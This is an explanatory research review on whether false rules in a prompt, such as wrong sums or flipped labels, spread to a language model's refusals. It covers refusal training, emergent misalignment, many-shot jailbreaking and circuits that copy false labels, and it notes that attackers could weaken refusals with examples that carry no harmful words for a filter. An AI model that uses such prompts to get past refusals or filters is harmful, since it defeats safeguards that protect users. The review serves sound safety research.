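# When altered rules in a prompt spread to a language model's safety behavior

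## Learning from a prompt, stored knowledge and refusals

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can pick up a new rule from a few examples in a user's prompt, even when the rule contradicts something they learned in training. Safety researchers want to know whether such a change affects only the task in the examples or also weakens unrelated behavior, especially the refusal of harmful requests.

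Suppose a user writes a prompt that lists 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asks for 3+3, and later asks how to build a weapon. For the sum, 7 is a reasonable reply, since both examples are one too high and the user seems to want the pattern continued. A reply of 6, perhaps with a remark about the errors, is also defensible. The right response to the weapon request is much clearer, because two wrong sums are no reason to think it is harmless. A model that would refuse the request on its own should refuse it here too. Whether models do behave this way has to be tested, and the answer is less obvious than it looks because the same process produces both replies.

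### How a model learns from its prompt

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

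Every factor depends on the full prompt, including the false sums. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to make the token that actually came next more likely. Most of what people call a model's knowledge is a by-product of this process. For example, 6 is the likely token after "3+3=" because it follows those characters in nearly all the text where they occur.

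In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by examples or other text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the term common in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the model an instruction, some worked examples (called demonstrations, or shots), or both, and it completed further cases "simply by predicting what comes next". A zero-shot prompt has only the instruction, while their few-shot prompts typically had between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. The effect of in-context learning lasts only while the prompt is present. In fine-tuning, the usual alternative, developers continue the training on new examples, which changes the weights, so the effect persists in every later conversation.

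Brown and colleagues left open whether a model that sees demonstrations learns a new task from them or recognizes one from its training. Sums that are all one too high are a useful test case because people rarely write them in earnest. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses this task, called off-by-one addition, to trace how a model comes to add the extra one.

A model's prior is what it would answer from training alone, before the prompt gives evidence for something else. In most few-shot prompts, the demonstrations agree with the prior, so we can't tell from a correct answer which of them produced it. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) separates their effects by using flipped labels, demonstrations in which the category names are swapped so that a glowing film review is labeled "negative". Flipped labels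 and false sums are both altered rules, which are regularities in the prompt that contradict the prior. Made-up labels, such as "foo" for positive reviews and "bar" for negative ones, are not altered rules because they give the model something new to learn without contradicting its prior.

A model overrides its prior when it follows the altered rule more often than guessing would. Wei and colleagues flip the labels in the demonstrations but score the model's answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flip perfectly gets 0% and a model that ignores it keeps its usual accuracy. With two labels, guessing gets about 50%, so accuracy clearly below that means the model has overridden its prior. Accuracy near 50% means the demonstrations have removed the prior without replacing it, though this is easy to misread as obedience to the new rule.

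### How developers train refusals

Pretraining does not give a model a policy on which requests to decline. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". To address this, they trained InstructGPT in stages, and later developers have largely kept the same order. In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good replies to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. For safety, the examples in this stage pair harmful requests with replies that decline them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own replies to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, a reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer.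 Finally, the team used the reward model's scores in reinforcement learning, where the model produces replies and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Preference optimization is training of this comparative sort: the model moves toward the preferred of two answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do it without a separate reward model. For any answer *y* to a prompt *x*, let *g*(*y*) be the amount by which this stage has raised the answer's log-probability:

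$$g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π<sub>0</sub> the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. For a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(a) - g(b)]\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is strongest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

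What a model learns about refusing depends mostly on which pairs of preferred and rejected answers the developers choose. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an open model, pairs a safe preferred answer with an unsafe rejected one for each harmful prompt. For harmless prompts, the rejected answer is a needless refusal. Without this second set, a model can do well in training by refusing anything that sounds alarming. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) fills the gaps in the same sentence template once with harmful terms and once with harmless ones, in dozens of languages, so that the surrounding wording doesn't reveal which prompts are harmful. The source of the refusals matters too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses refusals written by the model itself as the preferred answers, because the model was so unlikely to produce the human-written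 ones that training toward them made it refuse too much.

Preference optimization covers more than refusal training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an open recipe for its instruction-following model, in which about 110,000 of the 2.15 million supervised prompts (roughly 5%) and about 26,700 of the 260,000 preference prompts (roughly 10%) concern safety. Many of the preference pairs compare a large model's answer with a much smaller model's, which rewards general quality. If a model resists some prompt better after its preference stage, the refusal pairs are one of several possible explanations.

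Safe answers now include more than a flat "I can't help with that." *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced a choice between complying and refusing with a reward based on the answer's content, and used the method in GPT-5. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* · *s*. A severe violation gets zero reward, however useful it is. General guidance without operational detail can score well, and so can a refusal that offers a constructive alternative.

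On this account, a refusal is also a prediction. Training has made the words of a refusal likely after a harmful request, just as pretraining made "6" likely after "3+3=". The same weights produce both predictions, and both probabilities depend on the whole prompt.

### Three outcomes, two of them spread

Spread means a change in behavior outside the task whose rule the prompt altered. If a model answers 7 after the false sums but otherwise behaves exactly as it would have without them, it has learned only the altered rule, and there is no spread. There is spread if the model also starts giving false answers on other subjects, such as naming Lyon as the capital of France, or if its safety behavior changes so that it helps with the weapon.

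A general knowledge quiz is weak evidence of whether a model will still refuse harmful requests. A model could treat the sums as a game of wrong answers and get every European capital wrong, but still refuse the weapon request. It could also answer the geography questions correctly and then comply with that request.

Researchers usually measure refusals with the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. This rate can overstate spread in two ways. A model that has taken "answer wrongly" as the rule of the conversation might accept the weapon request and give instructions that could never work, which counts as compliance even though the danger is small. A model that gives general guidance of the kind Yuan and colleagues reward may also count as compliant if the judge looks only for a refusal.

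Emergent misalignment is a change in safety behavior in which a model gives broadly harmful or hostile answers after bad examples of one narrow kind. For example, a model trained only on insecure code may recommend violence to someone who asks about making money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for the effects of fine-tuning, while *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to the effects of bad examples in the prompt, which do not change the model's weights.

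Domingues and colleagues treat emergent misalignment as related to a weaker willingness to refuse but distinct from it. A misaligned model can give a hostile answer to an innocent question, where there was nothing to refuse. Their definition excludes bad answers within the training domain, such as bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice. It also excludes answers that are bad only because the model has become less capable. This second exclusion applies to false sums too, because a page of wrong arithmetic might simply confuse a model, and a confused answer doesn't show that its safety behavior has changed.

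### Three kinds of prompt that look alike

This report is about harmless altered rules, such as false sums, flipped labels and invented facts that would hurt nobody who believed them. The demonstrations contain no harmful requests or refusals.

Examples of harmful compliance also contradict what the model learned, but they alter its safety behavior directly. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) defines such an example as a harmful request followed by a helpful answer. The prior is refusal and the altered rule is compliance. A model that answers a further harmful request has therefore followed the demonstrations on their own task, which is override and not evidence of spread. Many-shot jailbreaking, which packs a prompt with hundreds of these examples, is also override.

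Some prompts are long but don't contradict what the model already knows. A hundred correct sums, for example, put a lot of text between the start of the conversation and the harmful request, and they show an assistant that answers whatever it receives. Dai and Patel build this kind of prompt from ordinary requests with helpful answers, which they call benign compliance demonstrations. A model already answers such requests, so the examples give it no new rule to learn.

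In practice the three overlap, which causes confusion. A prompt containing a hundred false sums, for example, is long and also alters a rule. If refusals weaken after it, the cause may be the falsehood, the length, or the steady run of compliant answers. Comparing it with a prompt of a hundred true sums in the same layout would show whether the falsehood matters. A direct test of spread to refusals therefore needs harmless altered rules in the prompt, harmful requests after them, and a comparison prompt that differs only in being true. Few experiments have all of these. Much of the evidence comes from related cases, such as the prompts of Liu and colleagues, whose demonstrations answer everyday questions with reckless advice on investing or extreme sports. Those demonstrations contain no refusal to override, but the advice in them is not harmless.

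### Altered rules in everyday prompts

A prompt can contradict a model's training for ordinary reasons. A company may number its support tickets so that priority 1 is the least urgent, and show the model twenty of them. A retrieved document may name a minister who took office after the training data ended, and a tool may return a price that has doubled since. A novelist may want three more chapters set in a country where water runs uphill. In each case the user wants the model to accept what the prompt says, so developers can't resolve the conflict by teaching models to trust their priors. If accepting such prompts also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, ordinary customization would make products less safe even without an attacker. Attackers could also weaken refusals with examples that contain no harmful words for a filter to catch. If it doesn't have this effect, developers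 can let models follow unusual local rules freely and focus their caution on other risks.

These texts also have different roles in the prompt. Liu and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which suggest a way of answering, from retrieved documents, which supply claims. Earlier assistant turns show what the model has already done, and tool outputs provide information from outside the conversation. A continuation framing presents text as behavior to continue, while another framing would present the same text as information to consult. For example, a prompt can use the line 1+1=3 as a worked example, followed by 3+3= and a blank to fill in. It can also quote the line from a child's homework that a parent wants checked, in which case the right answer to 3+3 is 6.

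## How readily models follow altered rules, by size and training

If a model ignores the false sums in its prompt, its refusal of a later weapon request reveals very little about whether altered rules spread to safety behavior, because the model never adopted the altered rule. It therefore helps to know which models follow such rules, and after how many examples. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with flipped labels. Early results suggested that model size was the deciding factor, but later ones show that training and the number of examples can matter as much. All of these experiments score answers on the altered task and none measures refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about spread.

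### The flipped-label test

Wei and colleagues ran the best-known version of this experiment in 2023. They used six tasks with two possible labels each, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, whether a comment is hate speech, or whether two questions mean the same thing. For every test item, they wrote a prompt with 32 demonstrations, 16 per label, followed by the unlabeled item. They repeated this while flipping the labels on a growing share of the demonstrations, from none to all, and always compared the model's answer with the true label.

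When half of the labels are flipped, a model can't learn from the demonstrations which label goes with which text. Flipping all of them leaves the demonstrations as informative as correct ones, provided the model treats "negative" as the label for good reviews.

Even a model that follows the flip every time rarely scores 0%, because it also makes ordinary mistakes, and reversing a mistake produces a correct answer. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of the items after normal demonstrations. Suppose also that flipped demonstrations make it reverse its usual answer on a share *q* of the items, whether or not that answer was right. Its accuracy is then

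$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-q) + (1-a)\,q$$

With *a* = 0.8 and *q* = 1, this gives 20%. With *q* = ½, it gives 50% for any *a*, so a model that follows the new rule half the time gets the same score as one that guesses.

Wei and colleagues tested five model families. GPT-3 came in four sizes, from about 350 million to 175 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI had not published the sizes of InstructGPT or Codex, a family trained on program code. Google's PaLM came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Flan-PaLM was the same three models after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions.

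The largest reported drop was for text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, whose accuracy fell from 90.3% with correct demonstrations to 22.5% with fully flipped ones. By the formula above, it reversed its usual answer on roughly 84% of the items. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Smaller models hardly reacted and often stayed above 50% even when every label was wrong. GPT-3 models of every size were in between, with accuracy falling to the level of guessing but no lower.

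Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. They found this surprising, since a larger model presumably has stronger priors to overcome. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems. The way they grouped models by size also weakens the conclusion. They counted the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, as "small" because it behaved like the small ones, so "small" was defined partly by the result. That model also did no better than guessing on two of the tasks even when the labels were correct, so it had no accuracy there to reverse.

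The results also depended on the task. When models classified sentences as subjective or objective, accuracy fell in every family and at every size, including the smallest. The researchers could not explain why. A weak prior about what counts as "subjective" would account for the drop, but they did not test that.

In a second comparison in the same paper, Wei and colleagues replaced the flipped labels with made-up ones and scored both versions by the labels in the prompt. On film reviews, the mid-sized text-curie-001 scored 74 points higher with the made-up labels than with the flipped ones. It could learn a new two-way mapping from the examples, but it failed when the mapping contradicted what the words "positive" and "negative" mean.

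### Small models that do follow the flip

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) wrote that their results in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* do not support Wei and colleagues' claim that small models ignore flipped labels. They tested Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon models, starting at 7 billion parameters, on nine tasks, using from zero demonstrations up to as many as each model could take in. They counted an answer as right when it matched the flipped label. When models could do the ordinary task, even the small ones generally did better than chance on the flipped version.

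On a two-label task the criteria are the same, since a model that scores above 50% on flipped labels scores below 50% on true ones, so the disagreement must come from something else. The models differ, and Kossen and colleagues often supplied more demonstrations, which probably matters a good deal.

Kossen and colleagues also measured how confident the models were, which accuracy doesn't show. Models learned ordinary labels fastest, arbitrary ones such as "A" and "B" more slowly, and flipped ones slowest of all. Their confidence on flipped labels then leveled off well below their confidence on ordinary labels. Telling the model in plain words that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference later. They concluded that examples in a prompt can't fully overcome a preference from pretraining, at least in these models.

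Size had no consistent effect on this remaining doubt. Entropy measures a model's uncertainty and is higher when the model spreads its probability over several answers. On film reviews, the gap in entropy between ordinary and flipped labels was 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter one. On sorting news stories by topic, the larger model had the larger gap, at 1.00 compared with 0.75.

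Kossen and colleagues also changed the rule within a prompt. Some prompts began with correct labels and switched to flipped ones, some did the opposite, and some alternated. Once a model had seen equally many examples of each rule, it favored the one it had seen most recently. An altered rule therefore has less influence when correct examples follow it. This matters for tests of whether an altered rule spreads to safety behavior, because a harmful request placed right after the false sums might get a different reply from one placed a page later.

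Even smaller models show at least some learning. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) includes models of 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, some of which don't use the transformer, the usual architecture of language models. On tasks such as hate speech detection, all of the models got better at giving the flipped label as the number of examples grew. Those that use self-attention, the transformer's way of relating each token to earlier ones, improved most. Improving is easier than overriding the true labels, however, because a model that starts by giving the true label nearly every time can improve a great deal on flipped labels and still only reach the level of guessing.

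Prompting sometimes clearly fails to make a model follow altered rules. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) uses a puzzle in which a model reads a list of steps and says whether they lead back to the starting point. When the answers "yes" and "no" were swapped, prompting alone did very badly, while fine-tuning on the swapped version worked much better.

### An override rate that can only be zero

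Krishna Kumar (2025) makes the strongest recent claim that small models can't follow flipped labels, in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with one, two, four or eight demonstrations. The main result was a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of predictions, and Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts of this length cannot redefine what a label means.

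The zero is a product of the definition. Let *y*\* be the true label of an item, φ(*y*\*) the label it gets after inversion, and *f* the model's answer. The paper defines the override rate as

$$P\big[f = y^* \ \text{and}\ f = \varphi(y^*)\big]$$

When every label is inverted, φ(*y*\*) never equals *y*\*, so no single answer can match both. The rate is therefore zero whether a model ignores the demonstrations, follows them perfectly, or guesses at random, and it can't distinguish these cases. The paper's abstract describes the measure as correctness under the flipped meanings. That would be a sensible measure, but the reported zero comes from a different one.

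The paper also reports the sensible measure, which it calls prompt alignment. With eight inverted demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the inverted label on 51.6% of film reviews in the IMDB collection and 52.6% in SST-2. It gave the true label on the remaining 48.4% and 47.4%. Without demonstrations, it had been right more than 90% of the time. Eight examples were enough to remove the model's strong tendency to give the true label, but not to make it follow the inverted rule consistently.

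With more examples, the model might have followed the inverted labels. A single inverted demonstration lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points on these sentiment tasks and eight lowered it by more than 40, so accuracy was still falling when the experiment stopped. Wei and colleagues had used 32 demonstrations. The prompts also opened with an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, which gave the model a reason to keep the labels' usual meanings.

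On one task, the inverted demonstrations made the model more accurate. When asked whether two questions were paraphrases, it was right 40.6% of the time without examples, 78.4% with eight correct examples and 71.6% with eight inverted ones. It apparently used the inverted examples to identify the task and mostly disregarded their labels. Examples that contradict a model's prior can thus help it recognize a task without teaching it the altered rule. A test of whether altered rules spread to safety behavior would miss this unless it also checked the model's answers on the altered task.

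### What training changes

PaLM and Flan-PaLM allow a cleaner comparison than models of different sizes because they differ only in instruction tuning. PaLM could override its prior and follow flipped labels. Flan-PaLM did no better than guessing at any of its three sizes, even when all the labels were flipped. But with made-up labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves the learning of new mappings but strengthens the use of priors even more.

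A plausible reason is that the demonstrations in instruction-tuning data are often unnecessary. If a prompt asks for the sentiment of a review and gives the labels "positive" and "negative", a model can answer without using the demonstrations. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed this shortcut. They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets with the instructions taken out and the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols, drawn from about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and unrelated words. To do well in this training, a model has to work out from the demonstrations which symbol goes with which kind of text. None of the training examples had flipped labels.

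The team then tested the models on flipped labels in six new tasks, with four demonstrations per label. They flipped the test labels too, so here a high score means the model follows the altered rule, and guessing again gives 50%. They also gave each model the same number of extra steps on ordinary instruction data, to check that the gains did not come just from longer training.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | With extra instruction tuning | With symbol tuning |
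|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, 8 billion | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53.0% |
| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion | 23.8% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion, longer pretraining | 27.3% | 26.5% | 62.3% |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion | 20.7% | 19.2% | 54.7% |

Symbol tuning raised the score by 26 to 35 points, while extra instruction tuning barely changed it. Wei, Hou and colleagues say this restored an ability that instruction tuning had taken away, since the symbol-tuned models did at least as well as PaLM without any tuning. But they note that the average score is not significantly better than guessing, so on average symbol tuning mostly stopped the models from defaulting to the usual meaning. The models did clearly override their priors on some tasks, including spotting complaints in tweets and recognizing legal sentences that overrule an earlier decision.

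The choice of symbols made a large difference. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% on flipped labels after training with unrelated words as labels, compared with 33.3% after training with numbers and 34.3% with letter combinations. Using unrelated words as labels trains a model to ignore what the words normally mean, which flipped labels also require, while numbers have little meaning to ignore. After training, the smallest model lost 6 to 7 points on tasks with ordinary labels, and the larger ones gained slightly.

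In the instruction-tuned column of the table, the largest model scores lowest on flipped labels because it is the best at the ordinary tasks and keeps using the ordinary labels. After instruction tuning, increasing a model's size made it slightly less likely to follow the altered rule.

Training on documents can also change how much a model relies on its prompt. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, law, economics and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and the team varied how many were from the same field as the question. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the documents in a later test supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. This held across the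 sizes tested. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that training does less to store knowledge in a model's weights when the answer is already in the prompt. Their misleading documents make false claims and do not demonstrate a rule, so this is a related case rather than a direct test, but it is a more recent sign that a model's susceptibility to a prompt depends on what its training rewarded.

None of this training was about safety. Flan-PaLM's resistance to flipped labels came from training on ordinary language tasks. These results don't show that training a model to refuse harmful requests would make it resist altered rules, or that symbol tuning would make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

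### A consistent rule and patternless falsehood

Flipped labels are wrong in a regular way that a model can learn. An early informal test with GPT-4 shows that false statements with no pattern are different. Each prompt contained up to 1,024 false equations followed by an unfinished one. Each false equation gave a sum of two single-digit numbers the result of some other random sum, as in 6+3=10 or 1+3=18. The test used 100 prompts for each length and counted any whole number other than the right answer as wrong.

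GPT-4 gave at most 38 wrong sums in 100, a peak it reached at 1,024 equations and at one earlier point. The write-up puts the earlier peak at 128 equations, but it also describes errors rising up to 32 equations and then falling until 128, so the peak was more likely at 32. After one to four false equations, GPT-4 sometimes gave no number and instead commented on the equations, for example that the sequence did not follow a pattern.

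This result does not prove that GPT-4 resisted an altered rule. The equations had nothing in common except that their answers were wrong. A model that picked up this pattern could have answered wrongly too, but it had no way to determine which wrong number should come next. When every sum is one too high, the pattern determines the next answer, and much smaller models than GPT-4 learn to give it in the off-by-one addition task, which the next section examines.

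Patternless labels can still make models favor wrong answers under other conditions. Ming Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small models without instruction tuning eight short descriptions of animals, each with a label, followed by a description of a dog. In one version, each label was picked at random from five nonsense words, so the labels contained no information about the animals. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". They had learned little beyond which words could fill the slot. In GPT-4's prompts, the right sum was a number like all the other answers, so learning what kind of answer fit would not have ruled it out. That may be part of why GPT-4 did so much better, although the models and tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

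Ming Liu also tried prompts in which every label was "cat", whatever the description. Accuracy on dogs fell from between 51% and 86% with balanced labels to 12% or less in all six models tested. Accuracy fell most in the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. It still got 42% of the dogs right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

A model may give wrong answers because it learned a rule, because it copied the words it saw, or because the prompt confused it. Flipped labels rule out simple copying, since both labels appear in the prompt and the model has to choose between them. Random false equations don't separate these explanations as clearly, so if refusals changed after a page of them, it would be hard to say what the model had learned.

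### More examples, larger models and reasoning training

Flipped-label results depend heavily on the number of examples. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues studied prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, including a task that swaps the labels of financial news sentences. Ming Liu cites their work as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models struggle even with that many. Both findings can be true if larger models need fewer examples.

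Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used the same task in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, mainly to test a mathematical account of how behavior shifts as examples accumulate. They gave each of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" a new meaning. The model learned the exchanged labels, and the account's predictions of how often it would use them correlated at 0.96 with its actual use. But the model needed substantially more examples to learn the labels than to adopt a persona, which the team taught it through yes-or-no answers about which statements it would agree with.

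In the persona experiments, behavior barely changed over the first examples, then changed quickly, then leveled off. If flipped labels follow a similar curve, a test with eight demonstrations may stop before the quick change begins, making a model that needs more examples look like one that can't learn the rule. This is another reason to be cautious about the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Semantic Anchors*, and about any finding that a model "ignores" an altered rule after a handful of examples.

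Bigelow and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B began to match a persona after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. This agrees with the original finding on scale, but the result is for personas rather than flipped labels. Several of the personas had traits that developers train models to avoid, such as psychopathy or narcissism. The result suggests that larger models pick up any pattern in the prompt sooner.

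Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that two models trained with reinforcement learning handled unusual rules poorly. When problems came with a rule contrary to fact, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper attributes the drop to the models reciting what they had memorized instead of reasoning from the new premise. Lower accuracy alone doesn't prove this, since a model can also accept an unfamiliar rule and then make mistakes in applying it. The problems also stated the rule outright instead of leaving the model to infer it from examples. Both models are small by current standards, so the figures are a poor guide to how the strongest reasoning models treat altered rules.

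### What scale implies for spread

The experiments in which larger models followed altered rules more readily don't support the conclusion that larger models are easier to talk out of their refusals. GPT-3, PaLM and the models in *In-Context Fixation* had no refusal training, and Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning consisted of ordinary language tasks. Kossen and colleagues state that their tests do not cover models trained with human feedback, which is where most refusals came from at the time.

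A model's score on flipped labels measures how readily it follows an altered rule, but not how well it limits the rule to where it applies. A larger model might follow the false sums more readily and also more reliably treat them as irrelevant to weapons, so override would increase with size while spread stayed flat or fell. It is equally possible that whatever makes a model quick to adopt the prompt's arithmetic also makes it quick to adopt other things from the prompt, in which case spread could increase too.

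When the examples in a prompt show harmful compliance, adding more of them increases the model's harmful compliance, but that increase is override rather than spread. To learn whether spread increases with model size, researchers would have to test for it directly in models of several sizes, using a matching prompt of true examples for comparison, and confirm that each model follows the altered rule. If spread comes with the ability to follow the rule, the models with the highest override should also show the largest rise in harmful compliance.

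## How a model computes an altered rule and weighs it against stored knowledge

When a model answers 7 to "3+3=" after the false sums, the prompt may have changed how it adds, or the model may have added as usual and then applied a correction. A correction at the end of a sum could easily affect only sums, whereas a general shift away from what the model learned in training could affect refusals too. Researchers can test for this difference in open models, because they can read and change the numbers inside them. Their experiments study either harmless altered rules or refusals, never the two together, so all of the evidence in this section is indirect.

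### True and false examples act alike until a late layer

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to those numbers. Within each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks transform the numbers at a single token. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the list into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities.

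Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, applied this final matrix after every layer, not just the last. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. They tested 11 models on 14 text classification tasks, with up to 40 demonstrations. The false prompts consistently labeled each category with another category's name, which extends flipped labels to tasks with more than two categories.

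In the early layers, true and false demonstrations led to about the same accuracy. After a "critical layer", accuracy rose with true demonstrations and fell with false ones. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), this split happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two tasks. After false demonstrations, the first 16 layers of GPT-J alone did better than the whole model on all but one task. The model's errors partly followed the false labels. On tasks with more than two categories, it chose the specific wrong label that the prompt called for about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as it did with none.

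Most of the late layers' effect on accuracy came from their attention heads. GPT-J averaged 37.4% accuracy with false demonstrations. Switching off only the late attention heads raised this to 47.6%, nearly the same as switching off the late layers entirely, while switching off only the late feed-forward blocks raised it to just 38.0%. Other models showed the pattern less clearly. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, switching off the late heads made no real difference.

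Some of the heads involved resemble induction heads, which continue repeated text and were described by Olsson and colleagues in 2022. Suppose "Harry Potter" occurs early in a document and "Harry" appears again later. A head in an earlier layer has stored, at the token "Potter", the information that "Harry" came just before it. The induction head uses this information to find "Potter" and makes it more likely as the next token.

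False induction heads do something similar with false labels. From a new item, they attend to the labels of earlier items in the same category and make those labels more likely. Halawi and colleagues scored every head for this behavior. If a head puts a total attention of *A*<sub>same</sub> on labels that follow items of the new item's true category, and *A*<sub>other</sub> on the remaining labels, then with *n* possible labels its score is

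$$A_{\text{same}} - \frac{A_{\text{other}}}{n-1}$$

The researchers removed the five highest-scoring attention heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the total. This reduced the accuracy gap between true and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average, with little loss of accuracy after true demonstrations. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers had chosen the five heads using only a toy task, sorting words into vegetables, sports and animals, so the same heads copy false labels in tasks as different as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. More than half of the gap remained, so other components must also contribute. A later section discusses head removal as a defense.

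These results favor the idea of a late correction. Halfway through GPT-J, the true answer still ranks above the false one, and the order reverses only when the late heads bring in labels from the prompt. In a control that supports this reading, Halawi and colleagues replaced the sentiment labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", and stopping early was no longer more accurate than guessing. The early layers had been favoring an answer the model knew from training, and there was no such answer for arbitrary letters.

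### How "+1" reaches a new sum

A model can copy a false label from the prompt, but it can't copy the answer 7 if no example contains a 7. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* tests off-by-one addition with numbers up to 999, using prompts in which the answer to the last sum never appears earlier. All six models tested learned the rule and improved with more examples. Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B) were nearly perfect after eight examples.

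The researchers used path patching on Gemma-2 9B to find out how it computes the altered rule. They ran the model on a prompt with true sums (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and one with false sums (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=). They then reran the false sums, replacing one attention head's output with its output from the true sums. They let the replacement reach only one chosen destination, such as the final logits or a later head, and kept everything else the same. If the answer moved from 7 back toward 6, that route was carrying part of the altered rule.

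The size of the movement shows how much the route carried. Let *F* be the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. The share of the rule that a route carries is then

$$\frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{false}}}{F_{\text{true}} - F_{\text{false}}}$$

This is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the preference for 6. The direct route from a single head in layer 39 to the output carried 27%. Working backward from heads like this one to the heads that feed them, the team arrived at three groups and proposed the following account:

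1. After "1+1=", the early layers produce the ordinary answer, 2, as the likely next token. The next token in the prompt turns out to be 3. At that token, *previous-token heads* look back to the "=" and record the discrepancy.
2. After "3+3=", the model again works out the ordinary sum, 6. *Function induction heads* look back at the answers in the examples, pick up the recorded discrepancy and write "+1" into the residual stream.
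3. In the last two layers, *consolidation heads* combine this with the rest of the computation, and the output is 7.

The second group of heads works like induction heads, except that it carries over an operation instead of a token. To check this, the team took the outputs of these heads and added them to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally repeat the number. Each head had a partial effect. One made the next digit more likely, another made the original digit less likely, and a third made all larger digits more likely. Together, nine heads raised the answer by one, even though the new prompt contained no addition.

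With 16 examples, Gemma-2 got 86% of the altered sums right. When the team disabled six function induction heads by replacing their outputs with those from the true-sums prompt, the model got 0% of the altered sums right and gave the ordinary answer 100% of the time. Disabling six random heads made little difference. Since ordinary addition came back perfectly, the false sums cannot have damaged the model's ability to add. The replacement outputs may have supported ordinary addition, so the result shows that the altered rule depends on these heads, but not how the model would behave without them.

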